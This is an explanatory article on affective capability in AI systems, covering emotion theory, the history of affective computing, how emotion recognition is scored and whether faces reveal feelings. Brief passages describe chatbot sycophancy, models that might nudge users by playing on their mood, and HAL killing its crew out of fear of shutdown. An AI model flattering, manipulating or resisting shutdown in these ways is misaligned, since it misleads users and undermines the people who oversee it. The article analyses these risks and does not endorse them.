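# Affective capability in AI systems and its effects on human judgement and oversight

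## What counts as affective capability

Affective capability is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to deal with affect, which means emotions, moods and feelings. It takes four forms. A system may recognise which emotion a person is showing, understand what caused the emotion and what would change it, or reply in a way that people take as caring. It may also have internal states that alter its behaviour much as emotions alter a person's. Engineers have been building machines that recognise and display emotion since the 1990s. A chatbot can now do both, and more, in one conversation, so people can easily mistake one ability for another, or take any of them as a sign that the machine feels something.

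### Emotion as psychologists describe it

Psychologists have no agreed definition of emotion. A 1981 review covered more than a hundred definitions, according to *What are emotions?* (Scherer, 2005). Psychologists agree much more on what an emotional episode contains. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) lists five components: an appraisal of the situation, an urge to act, bodily changes, outward expression and a subjective feeling.

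Appraisal is a fast evaluation of what an event means for a person's needs and goals. It explains why the same event can produce different emotions. Bonard (2024), in *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously*, gives the example of a mouse in the kitchen: someone who appraises it as a threat is afraid, and someone who appraises it as a nuisance gets angry. The appraisal prepares the person to flee, fight or give in, and changes their heart rate and blood pressure. Their face, voice and posture show something of the emotion, although people can partly control what they show. The feeling is the person's experience of this whole process.

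Scherer uses the word "feeling" only for that last component. In his view, William James's 1884 question "What is an emotion?" really meant "What is a feeling?", and the confusion started a debate that continued for more than a century. Scherer also separates emotions from moods. An emotion is a short, intense response to an event, in which most of the components change together, whereas a mood is weaker, may last for days and often has no clear cause.

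Theorists do not hold that every emotion must have all five parts. Bonard points out that chemical or electrical stimulation can apparently produce an emotion without an appraisal. One can therefore ask which parts of an emotion might have some counterpart in a machine without first settling whether the machine has a complete emotion.

A simpler description of affect uses two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) arranges emotion words on a circle with these scales as its axes. Pleasure is at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and relaxation at 315°. On a circle of radius 1, a word at angle θ has a valence of cos θ and an arousal of sin θ, so excitement scores about 0.7 on both scales and depression about −0.7.

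Reducing an emotion to two numbers, valence and arousal, is convenient for a computer but loses information. "Afraid" and "angry" fall almost on the same spot in Russell's plot because both are unpleasant and agitated, so a system that outputs only these numbers can hardly tell a frightened person from a furious one. The two emotions differ in appraisal, since a frightened person sees a danger while a furious one usually sees somebody to blame.

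### From emotion software to language models

The field of affective computing took its name from *Affective Computing*, a 1995 report by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Picard defined the term as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In a retrospective with the same title, Picard (2010) recalled a newspaper story about the inventor Manfred Clynes, who had built a machine that measured emotion from the way people pressed a button with one finger.

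Picard's 1995 report sorted computers by whether they could perceive affect and whether they could express it. Most computers of the time could do neither, and Picard ranked them below a dog. The Apple Macintosh expressed a little affect by showing a smiling disk icon when the user inserted a disk, but it could not perceive any. A piano-teaching program that Picard imagined would perceive affect, so it could detect a pupil's frustration and slow the lesson down. A machine could also do both. Picard left out computers that act on emotions of their own because she thought they raised ethical and philosophical questions too large for the report.

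Picard's 1997 book, also called *Affective Computing*, widened the list. According to the summary in Aulbach's *Artificial Intelligence, ethics and empathy* (2024), Picard argued that a genuinely intelligent computer must be able to recognise, understand and even express emotions. Around the same time Cynthia Breazeal, also at MIT, built Kismet, a robot head with movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips. Kismet used features such as pitch and loudness to sort a speaker's tone of voice into five kinds (approval, prohibition, attention, comfort and neutral). It answered with babble and facial expressions such as anger, interest and sadness. Breazeal said that Kismet was not conscious and had no feelings.

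Kismet's designers had to decide in advance which emotions the robot would handle. Nobody has to do this for a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Its training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, most of it by human authors. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of writing.

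Language models learn to represent emotion as a by-product of learning to predict text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, argues that a good predictor of human writing probably needs some internal record of the writer's emotional state. A frustrated customer words a complaint differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel makes different choices from a calm one.

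A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Developers train it to do so in a second stage, called post-training. Much of this stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. Developers can teach the model to be helpful and honest, but they cannot provide an example for every situation, so it fills the gaps with what it learned about people during pretraining. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language companion to the study, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Other companies can fine-tune the finished model again, for instance to make it friendlier.

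### The four capabilities

Aulbach describes recognising, understanding and expressing emotion as three distinct areas of computer science. Research on language models has added a fourth, which concerns the machine's own state. A chatbot may combine all four, but each can also occur alone.

*Emotion recognition* is assigning an emotion to a person from the face, voice, body signals or words. The system has access only to what the person shows or what a sensor picks up, not to the feeling itself. Picard used "recognizing emotions" to mean measuring behaviour that very probably goes with an underlying emotion. A call-centre program that only marks a caller's voice as angry has recognition and none of the other capabilities. Researchers usually score such a program against the opinions of human observers, so a high score means that it agrees with them.

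*Emotional understanding* means working out what causes an emotion, how it will develop and what would change it. This can be done from the situation alone, without a face or voice. In one of Picard's examples, a computer matches the winning lottery number to its user's bet and predicts that the user will walk in elated. But the user may walk in distraught because the ticket is missing, and a computer without emotion recognition would not correct its prediction.

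*Displayed empathy* means responses that people take as understanding and caring, whatever process produces them. Suppose an insurer's software opens its reply to every life-insurance claim with the same few kind sentences. A widow may find them comforting, although the program has registered only the type of form she filled in.

A *functional emotion* is an internal state that changes a model's behaviour much as an emotion changes a person's. The term does not imply that the model feels the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues apply it to a language model whose internal representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave like a person experiencing the emotion. Picard suggested a looser version in 1995, when she proposed labelling a computer's state "frustration" if it had received too much conflicting information. In a warehouse controller built that way, contradictory orders might raise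 an internal frustration level, and above some threshold the program would switch from a careful plan to a crude one. The controller would never deal with people and could not express anything, so it would have none of the other three capabilities. Such a state can be just as hard to see from outside in a language model because, as Anthropic notes, it can affect what the model does without any emotional wording in the output.

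### Capability and feeling

Subjective experience is separate from all four. A state is subjectively experienced if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is for a person in pain. Recognition and understanding concern somebody else's emotion, and a psychiatrist can explain a panic attack without having one. Displayed empathy concerns outward behaviour. Picard doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, but she was ready to bet that they would one day feign them better than humans do.

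Functional emotion comes closer because it concerns the system's own state, but it resembles only the part of a human emotion that influences action. Whether the system also feels anything remains open, and Sofroniew and colleagues state that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience. Lacking these capabilities would not show that a system feels nothing, either. A distressed newborn cannot explain anyone's emotions or console anyone, but few people doubt that it feels something.

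### A dismissed employee and a furious email

Suppose a man learns one afternoon that his employer has dismissed him. Late that evening he asks a chatbot to help him write a furious email to his manager, and he wants to send it tonight.

Emotion recognition would detect the swearing and capital letters and label him angry. The label is useful because it distinguishes his request from a calm one for help with a formal complaint, but it may be wrong. He may mostly be frightened about the rent, and fear and anger score similarly on valence and arousal. He may also have calmed down hours ago and simply want a strongly worded letter.

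A system with emotional understanding would go further and work out what the anger is about. Scherer and Moors review evidence that people have a stronger urge to attack when they blame someone else for a bad event, and that the urge sometimes weakens when they learn the other person was not responsible. So it matters whether the manager chose to dismiss him or passed on a decision from head office. Emotions also change quickly as people reconsider what happened, while an email stays in the manager's inbox. A system that understood this could suggest saving the draft until morning and ask whether he still needs a reference. If it misjudged the cause, it might soothe him into dropping a legitimate grievance. A system that can work out what would calm him can also work out what would make him angrier, or what he would be likely to buy late at night.

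Displayed empathy might keep him in the conversation long enough to hear the suggestion. The chatbot can acknowledge how humiliating the day has been without endorsing the email. But it can easily slip from "this must hurt" to "you are right, send it", which would be sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery that the facts or the merits do not warrant. The chatbot has only his side of the story. If it tells him that the dismissal was plainly unlawful because he wants to hear it, its warmth makes him more receptive to bad advice.

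It is harder to say what a functional emotion would contribute, since the user never sees it directly and the draft might read smoothly whichever emotion was active. Sofroniew and colleagues included a similar message among their test prompts, from a worker whose colleague had taken credit for a project and won a promotion with it. If a state resembling calm were active in the model, it might make the draft more restrained, while one resembling anger could make the accusations harsher. Under repeated demands, a state resembling desperation might lead the model to produce anything that would end the exchange.

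Together, the capabilities suggest an adviser that can detect when its user is in no condition to decide. Tretter, in *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities?* (2024), makes a case for such a system, with military commanders under stress as his main example. It would warn them when emotion was likely to impair their judgement and, if a warning was not enough, recommend waiting or handing the decision to somebody else. Tretter also identifies two risks. People already find it hard to contradict a computer's recommendation, and it becomes harder if others can attribute their disagreement to their emotional state. The system could also push users towards a particular choice by timing and wording its advice to suit their mood. The dismissed man may have a good reason to write tonight, perhaps because he wants a dated record of what his manager said, but he would have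 to justify this to a system that had already classed him as too angry to judge.

His ability to win that argument is a small example of human oversight, which means people noticing when an AI system goes wrong and being willing and able to correct or stop it. He has to notice that the draft accuses his manager of something he cannot prove. He has to want to change it, which may be less likely if the chatbot has seemed to be the only one on his side all evening. He also has to be able to change it, which he can't do if the chatbot has access to his mailbox and sends the message itself. The company that runs the chatbot has oversight on a larger scale, since it can test, retrain or withdraw the model.

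Internal states make affective capability harder to notice. Picard raised the problem in 1995 with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that becomes afraid of disconnection and kills all but one of the crew. She wrote that if scientists ever give computers internal emotional states, people should be able to observe those states. HAL's crew would then have seen its fear as soon as it learned that they planned to turn it off.

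## How emotion recognition is scored

To test emotion recognition, researchers need recordings of people, a label for each recording (called the ground truth) and a rule for marking a system's answers against the labels. A label may be the emotion that researchers asked an actor to show or the one that observers chose, and either may differ from what the person felt. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the kind of label used.

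### From recordings to labels

The easiest way to get recordings of every emotion is to ask people to act them. For Emozionalmente, an Italian collection, 431 speakers recorded 6,902 clips, 986 for each of seven categories (anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutrality, sadness and surprise). Each clip is labelled with the emotion the speaker was asked to perform. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* that this label describes how the speaker produced the clip, and that listeners may hear a different emotion.

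Other recordings come from podcasts, talk shows and television. MSP-Podcast 2.0 contains 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers, according to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026). Nobody told these speakers what to express, so the labels have to come from listeners. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) gathered 35 speech collections in 15 languages and classed 28 as acted and seven as "in the wild". The "in the wild" group still includes some acted speech, since one of the seven is MELD, a 2019 collection of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*.

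Researchers then usually clean the recordings. *EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut MELD down to 5,000 clips by removing those that were shorter than a second, had canned laughter, or were spoiled because the camera had moved off the speaker. Annotators can judge the remaining clips more reliably, but a system in everyday use will also have to process clips like the ones removed.

The next decision is which answers to allow. One track of the annual emotion recognition challenge MER 2026 has six categories, while one test of faces has 40. Annotators agree more easily when the list is short, but one who hears disappointment may have to label it sadness. Many projects also use scales. MSP-Podcast's listeners rate valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds) from 1 to 7.

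Several observers then label each clip. For the track on listeners' emotions in *MER 2026*, Lian, Jia and colleagues (2026) first gave student annotators 12 trial clips and dropped anyone who differed greatly from the majority. This catches careless annotators, but it can also exclude people who read emotion differently, so that the remaining annotators agree more than the public would.

Finally, researchers merge the votes, usually by taking the majority for categories and the average for scales, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes for MSP-Podcast. If no category has a majority, researchers may accept the one with the most votes, which requires a rule for ties. Giordano and colleagues took whichever tied emotion came first in their list. Others drop the clips without agreement, so the test contains only the clearer cases.

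Guo and colleagues used the more elaborate Dawid–Skene method. It estimates the likely label of each clip from the votes, then estimates how reliable each annotator is by comparing their votes with those labels. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle, so that a vote from an annotator who often mistakes anger for neutrality counts for less. Reprocessing MELD's basic labels changed 24.2% of them, in a few cases because the same clip had appeared twice with different labels. The same system could therefore receive a different score on those clips under the new labels.

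### Accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa

The simplest score is accuracy:

accuracy = number of correct answers / number of clips

Suppose a test has 80 neutral clips and 20 angry ones, and a system answers "neutral" every time. Its accuracy is 80%, although it misses every angry clip.

Macro-F1 exposes this. It starts from two figures for each emotion. Precision is the share of the system's "angry" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the angry clips that it finds. F1 combines them, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all C emotions:

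F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = (F1 of emotion 1 + … + F1 of emotion C) / C

For neutral, the system's precision is 0.80 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 1.6 / 1.8, or about 0.89. For anger, recall is zero, so F1 counts as zero. The average of the two F1 scores is about 0.44. Some researchers prefer weighted F1, which weights each emotion by its number of clips. This raises the score to 0.8 × 0.89, or about 0.71, which again makes the system look respectable even though it recognises none of the anger clips.

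The same gap appears in real tests. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on DailyDialog, a set of written conversations in which 83% of utterances are labelled "neutral". LLaMA-70B had a weighted F1 of 0.75 but a macro-F1 of 0.40. Precision can mislead too. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 was right every time it answered "fear" but found only about one in forty fearful clips, for an F1 of 0.05.

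Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, or between an annotator and a system, after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one annotator labels 60% of clips neutral, 20% angry and 20% sad, and another labels 50% neutral, 30% angry and 20% sad. If they labelled at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 40% of clips. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, which is half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The system that always answers "neutral" has a kappa of 0, because its actual agreement with the labels and its chance agreement are both 80%.

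When annotators rate intensity, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 7, the penalty is 1 for ratings of 7 and 6, and 49 for ratings of 7 and 0.

### How far observers agree

In September 2026 Ben Khalifa and colleagues checked the labels of four older conversation datasets, MELD, EmoryNLP, DailyDialog and IEMOCAP. They took 200 utterances from each and asked four new annotators to choose one emotion per utterance from the dataset's own list. Counting the original label as a fifth opinion, at least four of the five matched for only 35% of utterances, and most of those utterances were neutral. The average pairwise kappa was 0.43 for MELD, 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and only 0.14 for EmoryNLP. Like MELD, EmoryNLP uses scenes from *Friends*, but its categories include "peaceful" and "powerful".

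Ambiguous utterances tended to have no explicit emotion word and an unclear purpose, or several purposes at once. "Well, that's just great" could be a joke, a complaint or sincere praise. The samples had to include every emotion on each list, so rare emotions may be more common in them than in ordinary talk, where agreement could be higher. Even so, a single label is a weak standard for many of these utterances.

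People also often disagree when they can hear the voice. Five listeners judged each Emozionalmente clip, and Giordano and colleagues found that 66.4% of the votes matched the intended emotion. The label with the most votes matched it for 79.1% of clips, because pooling votes cancels some individual errors. When all five listeners agreed, they always chose the intended emotion. When the top label had only two votes and every other label had at most one, it matched for 48% of clips. The most common confusions were between fear and sadness, joy and surprise, and disgust and sadness.

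Observers can disagree for different reasons. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examined annotators' individual answers in three text datasets. One consists of 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, for which three annotators could each name up to three emotions. The two most active annotators named the same emotion first in 42% of passages, but had at least one emotion in common in 62%. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. Much of their disagreement therefore came from overlapping categories.

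The remaining annotator had labelled only 184 passages. This annotator's macro-F1 agreement with the other two was about 0.08 when blanks counted as answers, and nearly 0.4 on the labelled passages alone. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the blanks. Excluding them may not explain the whole increase, though, because the two active annotators also agreed more with each other on those 184 passages.

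Raters' personal habits also affect the labels. Some of the 82 raters in the GoEmotions dataset regularly ticked more emotions than others who had judged the same texts. Some also tended to combine a particular pair, such as fear and nervousness, while others used the two separately. In BRIGHTER, where raters score the strength of each emotion from 0 to 3, they disagreed much more about whether fear was present than about whether anger was. When they thought an emotion was present, their strength ratings varied by a similar amount for all six emotions. None of these differences can be seen in a single agreement score.

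### Marking a system when there is no single answer

Suppose five listeners hear a clip, and three choose joy while two choose surprise. Researchers can mark a system against the majority label, accept any label that at least one annotator chose, or compare the system's probabilities with the whole distribution of votes. A common measure for the last method is the Brier score, where p is the share of votes for an emotion, q is the probability that the system gives it, and lower is better:

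Brier score = sum over all emotions of (q − p)²

| System's answer | Majority label | Any annotator | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy 60%, surprise 40% | right | right | 0 |
| Joy 100% | right | right | 0.32 |
| Surprise 100% | wrong | right | 0.72 |
| Anger 100% | wrong | wrong | 1.52 |

The majority label is easy to understand and suits a program that must pick one answer, but it treats a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one. When Giordano and colleagues trained a system on the listeners' most popular labels, its accuracy was 92% on unanimous clips and 48% on ties. Part of that drop comes from the labels, because ties are broken by the order of a list and a system that picks the other tied emotion is marked wrong.

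Any-annotator matching is much more lenient. The eight language models that Ben Khalifa and colleagues tested scored between 70% and 97% under this rule, across models and datasets. But if five people have chosen three different emotions from a list of seven, a random guess counts as right 43% of the time, and adding annotators can only enlarge the set of accepted answers. The rule also favours safe answers. When the models agreed with one another, between 76% and 86% of their shared answers were neutral or positive, and they still missed fear and disgust. Any-annotator matching can separate defensible answers from clear mistakes, but the resulting percentage is a poor measure of skill.

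Predicting the distribution of votes keeps information that a majority label discards. A call centre might want to transfer a caller to a person even if the probability of anger is only 40%, and a majority label would hide that possibility. Giordano and colleagues compared systems trained on the most popular label with systems trained on all five votes. They were almost equally good at naming the most popular emotion, with an average recall across emotions of 0.731 and 0.736 respectively, but training on all the votes improved the Brier score from 0.236 to 0.162. The choice of score can decide which method looks better. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) found that training on single labels could give a higher F1, while training on vote shares gave probabilities closer to the spread of human judgements.

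Five votes are a small sample, however, and another five listeners might have split differently. Vote shares also lose information about who chose what. Öhman and colleagues describe a passage for which one annotator chooses both fear and anticipation, another chooses only fear, and a third sees no emotion. Fear gets two thirds of the possible votes and anticipation one third. The shares would be the same if two annotators chose only fear and the third chose only anticipation, even though nobody would then have found both emotions in the passage. A system can therefore match the vote shares perfectly without distinguishing a mixed emotion from a disputed one, so researchers also need to keep the individual votes.

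### Reading the answer out of a model

Scores for language models also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave two audio language models, which accept sound as well as text, five versions of the same instruction. One version asked only for the emotion, while others first asked for a transcript or a description of the voice. On TESS, a set of acted English clips, one model's macro-F1 differed by 49 percentage points between the best and worst versions.

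*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, October 2026) found that a model's score on the EmoNet-Face-HQ test could depend heavily on the prompt. For this test, four psychology experts rated 40 emotions from 0 to 7 on 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Its creators had concluded that vision-language models, which accept images and text, did not reliably beat random guessing on average. But one of their prompts demanded exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected three had to list 22 others. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted kappa of about zero on the five emotions that the experts agreed on most. With another prompt, which gave examples and did not fix the number of emotions, it reached 0.43.

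Hallmen and colleagues then tested eleven openly available models by asking a separate question about each emotion, such as whether the face expressed anger, and recording the probability that the model gave to "yes" as the start of its answer. A model's written list omits any emotion it rates as unlikely, but its probabilities still rank faces by how likely they are to show that emotion. On the same five emotions, the models' average agreement with an individual expert rose from 0.425 for written ratings to 0.553 for probabilities, compared with 0.468 between two experts. About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the rest from using probabilities.

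This does not make the models better judges of faces than experts. Averaging removes an individual expert's personal habits, and the average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.563. Only one model was clearly above that level. The comparison also depends on how Hallmen and colleagues converted the models' outputs. They ranked each model's probabilities and mapped them onto the experts' spread of ratings. Without that step, the models averaged 0.415, below the agreement between two experts. Over all 40 emotions, the experts agreed with each other at only 0.202, so their ratings are a weak standard for judging a model.

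The gain was also small on real photographs. Hallmen and colleagues used 2,052 pictures of 171 people posing six expressions, and reading probabilities raised average accuracy by three percentage points. When they removed the neutral expression, reading probabilities lowered accuracy slightly. Their results are good evidence that the original test underestimated the models, but much weaker evidence that the models match experts outside that test.

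### Current results for voice and video

Tests of emotion recognition use different recordings, categories and scores, so no single figure describes how well systems now perform. Systems score higher when the speech is acted. The best system that Giordano and colleagues tested identified the intended emotion in Emozionalmente's acted recordings with an average recall of 0.825 across seven categories.

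*Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) reports an October comparison of systems on 3,113 clips of natural speech from MSP-Podcast, with eight emotions. The paper's own system had the best macro-F1, 0.402, when it used both the voice and a transcript, and scored 0.383 from the voice alone. DeepSER, an earlier design that also combines voice and transcript, effectively tied with the best score at 0.400. The best of six general audio language models reached 0.311 without extra training. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the two general audio language models they tested scored below specially trained systems on all 30 datasets where they could compare them.

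The six general models gave even worse probabilities. Predicting each emotion's usual frequency for every clip came closer to the listeners' votes than any of them did. Bellver-Soler and colleagues also found that these models relied mostly on the words. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best of the six, kept 84% of its macro-F1 when given only a transcript. On 17 other collections, in which the words gave no clue to the emotion, the best general model scored 0.281 and the researchers' own system scored 0.419. A general model might therefore miss the distress of a caller who says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice. All six have fewer than ten billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so larger commercial models may do better.

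Adding video of a face to a voice recording helps systems recognize emotion if the face is the speaker's. In baseline tests for the MER 2026 challenge, Lian and colleagues combined voice, words and video and reached a weighted F1 of 82% for speakers' emotions, compared with 76.5% for the best system using voice alone. The challenge also included a task to identify the emotion of the listener, who is visible but silent. On 574 such clips, the best combined baseline reached 57%, slightly less than the 59% from video alone, because the voice and words were the speaker's.

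The second-placed team in that track raised the figure to 76.25%. *From Expression to Reaction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained first on speakers whose faces matched their labels, and then on silent listeners that the system had labelled itself. When the video left two emotions almost equally likely, a language model used the speaker's words and tone to choose between them. The speaker's emotion could thus help explain the listener's reaction without replacing it.

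Results on less controlled video are lower. *A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Emotional Expression Recognition* (2026) describes the model that won the expression track of another competition, ABAW 2026. On the clips available during development, adding sound to video raised its macro-F1 from 0.434 to 0.513, and smoothing its predictions over time raised it to 0.537. It scored 0.391 on the competition's test, so results on development data can overstate performance.

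Guo and colleagues tested models on 800 film and television clips with confident labels, covering seven emotions. Gemini 3, a general model from 2025, had an accuracy of 61% and a macro-F1 of 0.53. Qwen-3 reached 70% and 0.63 after fine-tuning on other clips from the same collection. Its F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.76 for disgust but fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for joy. Gemini 3 also labelled 50 continuous monologues, where it detected 82% of the points at which the emotion changed and gave the right basic emotion for 71% of the utterances. The monologues were scripted performances, and actors may make a change of emotion easier to notice than people do in ordinary conversation.

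## Whether feelings can be inferred from faces, voices and words

A system can agree with every label in a test and still be wrong about what people feel. Going from an expression to an emotion takes a further argument, which usually runs like this:

1. People who have a given emotion usually make a typical expression, such as a scowl in anger.
2. People rarely make that expression without the emotion.
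3. Both of these hold across people, situations and cultures.
4. A system that detects the expression therefore detects the emotion.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examined this argument for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a press release about their review, counts more than 1,000 published findings among its evidence. The review judges the argument by reliability, specificity and generalisability, which correspond to the three premises. With a vertical bar standing for "given", the first two are:

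reliability = P(expression | emotion)

specificity = 1 − P(expression | no emotion)

Barrett and colleagues treat rates of 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They add a criterion, validity, which requires independent evidence that the person is in the emotional state.

### How often angry people scowl

To measure reliability, researchers provoke an emotion, often with a film clip, and record the face. They then code the recording with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible muscle movement a number. The expression that many psychologists propose for anger combines four movements: lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tense lower eyelids and tightened lips. Researchers check how often all or some of these movements appear together when participants report anger or watch something meant to cause it.

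The review's main evidence is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people showed the expected expression in 22% of emotional episodes, with rates from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. The correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of its expression averaged 0.31. By the review's own cut-offs, this is weak support.

People match the expected expressions much more closely when they pose on request. In studies of students from seven countries, the poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the expected expressions moderately to strongly. But a pose shows what people believe an angry face looks like, so a system that does well on acted recordings may have learned that shared belief and little about how people behave when they are angry.

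Barrett's own summaries give different figures for how often people scowl when angry. In the press release she says about 25%, without naming a study. The nearest average in the review is 22%, which covers all six emotions. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, and a magazine article by Barrett that Pocket reprinted gives about 35%.

The 35% in *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) comes from a later version of the meta-analysis and includes partial scowls, in which only some of the movements appear. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average rate of 13% across the six emotions for complete expressions and 23% when they also counted partial ones. So the rise from 25% to 35% does not mean that researchers have since found angry people scowling more. On either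 figure, most angry people in these experiments did not scowl.

### What a scowl is worth as evidence

Researchers know less about specificity, because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion. The examples that Barrett and colleagues found are discouraging. People can deliberately produce the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth, although psychologists long regarded it as a sign of real happiness. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled this way, all while interacting with other people. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which people smiled during a frustrating task as well as a delightful one.

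One explanation is that people use their faces to influence each other. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* argues that an "angry" face often conveys condemnation and a "happy" one approval or appeasement. For example, a teacher can scowl to quieten a noisy class without being angry.

An employer or a shop that uses emotion recognition sees the scowl and wants to know the chance of anger. Bayes' rule gives it:

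P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

Take 1,000 people, of whom 10% are angry. If 30% of the angry people scowl, that makes 30 scowls. If 5% of the other 900 scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating, that makes 45 more. Only 30 of the 75 scowling people are angry, so a scowl means anger 40% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and changing them changes the answer a great deal:

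| Example | Angry people who scowl | Others who scowl | People who are angry | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Everyone is reading small print | 30% | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Quiet office | 30% | 5% | 2% | 11% |
| Complaints desk | 30% | 5% | 50% | 86% |
| Anger nearly always shows | 70% | 5% | 10% | 61% |

In the starting case, a scowl raises the chance of anger from 10% to 40%. A shop assistant who sees one could reasonably ask whether something is wrong, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting a job applicant. The European Union now bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. The absence of a scowl is even less informative. Of the 925 people who do not scowl, 70 are angry, so the chance of anger falls only from 10% to about 8%.

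All of this assumes that the software detects scowls without error. In a 2017 competition that Barrett and colleagues describe, programs that coded facial movements were less than 83% accurate on everyday images, compared with over 90% on posed pictures taken in good light. Newer software may well be more accurate, but even a perfect scowl detector would be wrong about anger 60% of the time in the starting case.

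### The case for common expressions

Basic emotion theory, developed mainly by the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that emotions such as anger and fear each evolved with their own signals. Ekman tested the theory among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. He read them short emotional stories and asked them to show how their faces would look in each situation, then showed American students videotapes of nine of the participants. Choosing from six emotions, the students identified happiness 73% of the time, sadness 68%, anger 51% and disgust 46%, but did no better than chance for surprise or fear. Across many later studies, most of which also offered a list of answers, people in Western countries chose the expected emotion about 85% of the time, compared with 72% for people in less similar cultures.

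Modern defenders of the theory accept that an emotion need not have one fixed facial expression. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues acknowledge that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also study gaze, voice, head movements, posture and touch. If people express emotions with the whole body over several seconds, an experiment that looks for one arrangement of facial muscles will miss much of the signal. A low rate of complete scowls is then evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but not against this broader one.

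Witkower and colleagues defend the link between emotion and expression in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols. They point out that the link is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also argue that the meta-analysis left out relevant studies, such as those that compared the same person at different moments, and that including them would have shown a stronger link.

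The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner have tried to avoid posed photographs altogether. They and their colleagues studied thousands of more natural faces, voices and gestures, and distinguished at least 25 kinds of emotional experience, each with its own typical causes and expressions. In the largest study, they used software to label faces in more than six million online videos. They concluded that sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide, which is also the title of a post that reprints the study's abstract (Bownds, 2020).

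The videos could not show what the people in them felt. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* addresses that weakness with 45,231 recorded reactions by people in North America, Europe and Japan who also reported their own emotions. The researchers found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish reported experiences, along with some cultural differences in how people show emotion. This is the defenders' best evidence because it connects people's facial expressions to their own reports of what they felt.

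### The critics' answer

Barrett replies that the video study's results reflect the researchers' assumptions. English speakers in India labelled 186,744 short clips by choosing from 29 emotion words, "neutral" and "unsure". The researchers dropped a third of the labels, trained a neural network on the rest and ran it on the six million videos. The annotators could see the scene around each face, so the setting may have influenced their labels. The study may therefore show that faces one group of people would call "triumphant" appear at similar events around the world, but this does not establish whether the people felt triumph.

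Srinivasan and Martinez, whose study Barrett describes, searched with more languages. They used emotion words in six languages to collect over seven million images of faces. Only 35 facial configurations appeared in the results for all six, and they accounted for 1.87% of the images. None matched the expressions that basic emotion theory proposes. Internet pictures are an unusual sample of human life, and this objection applies to the evidence on both sides.

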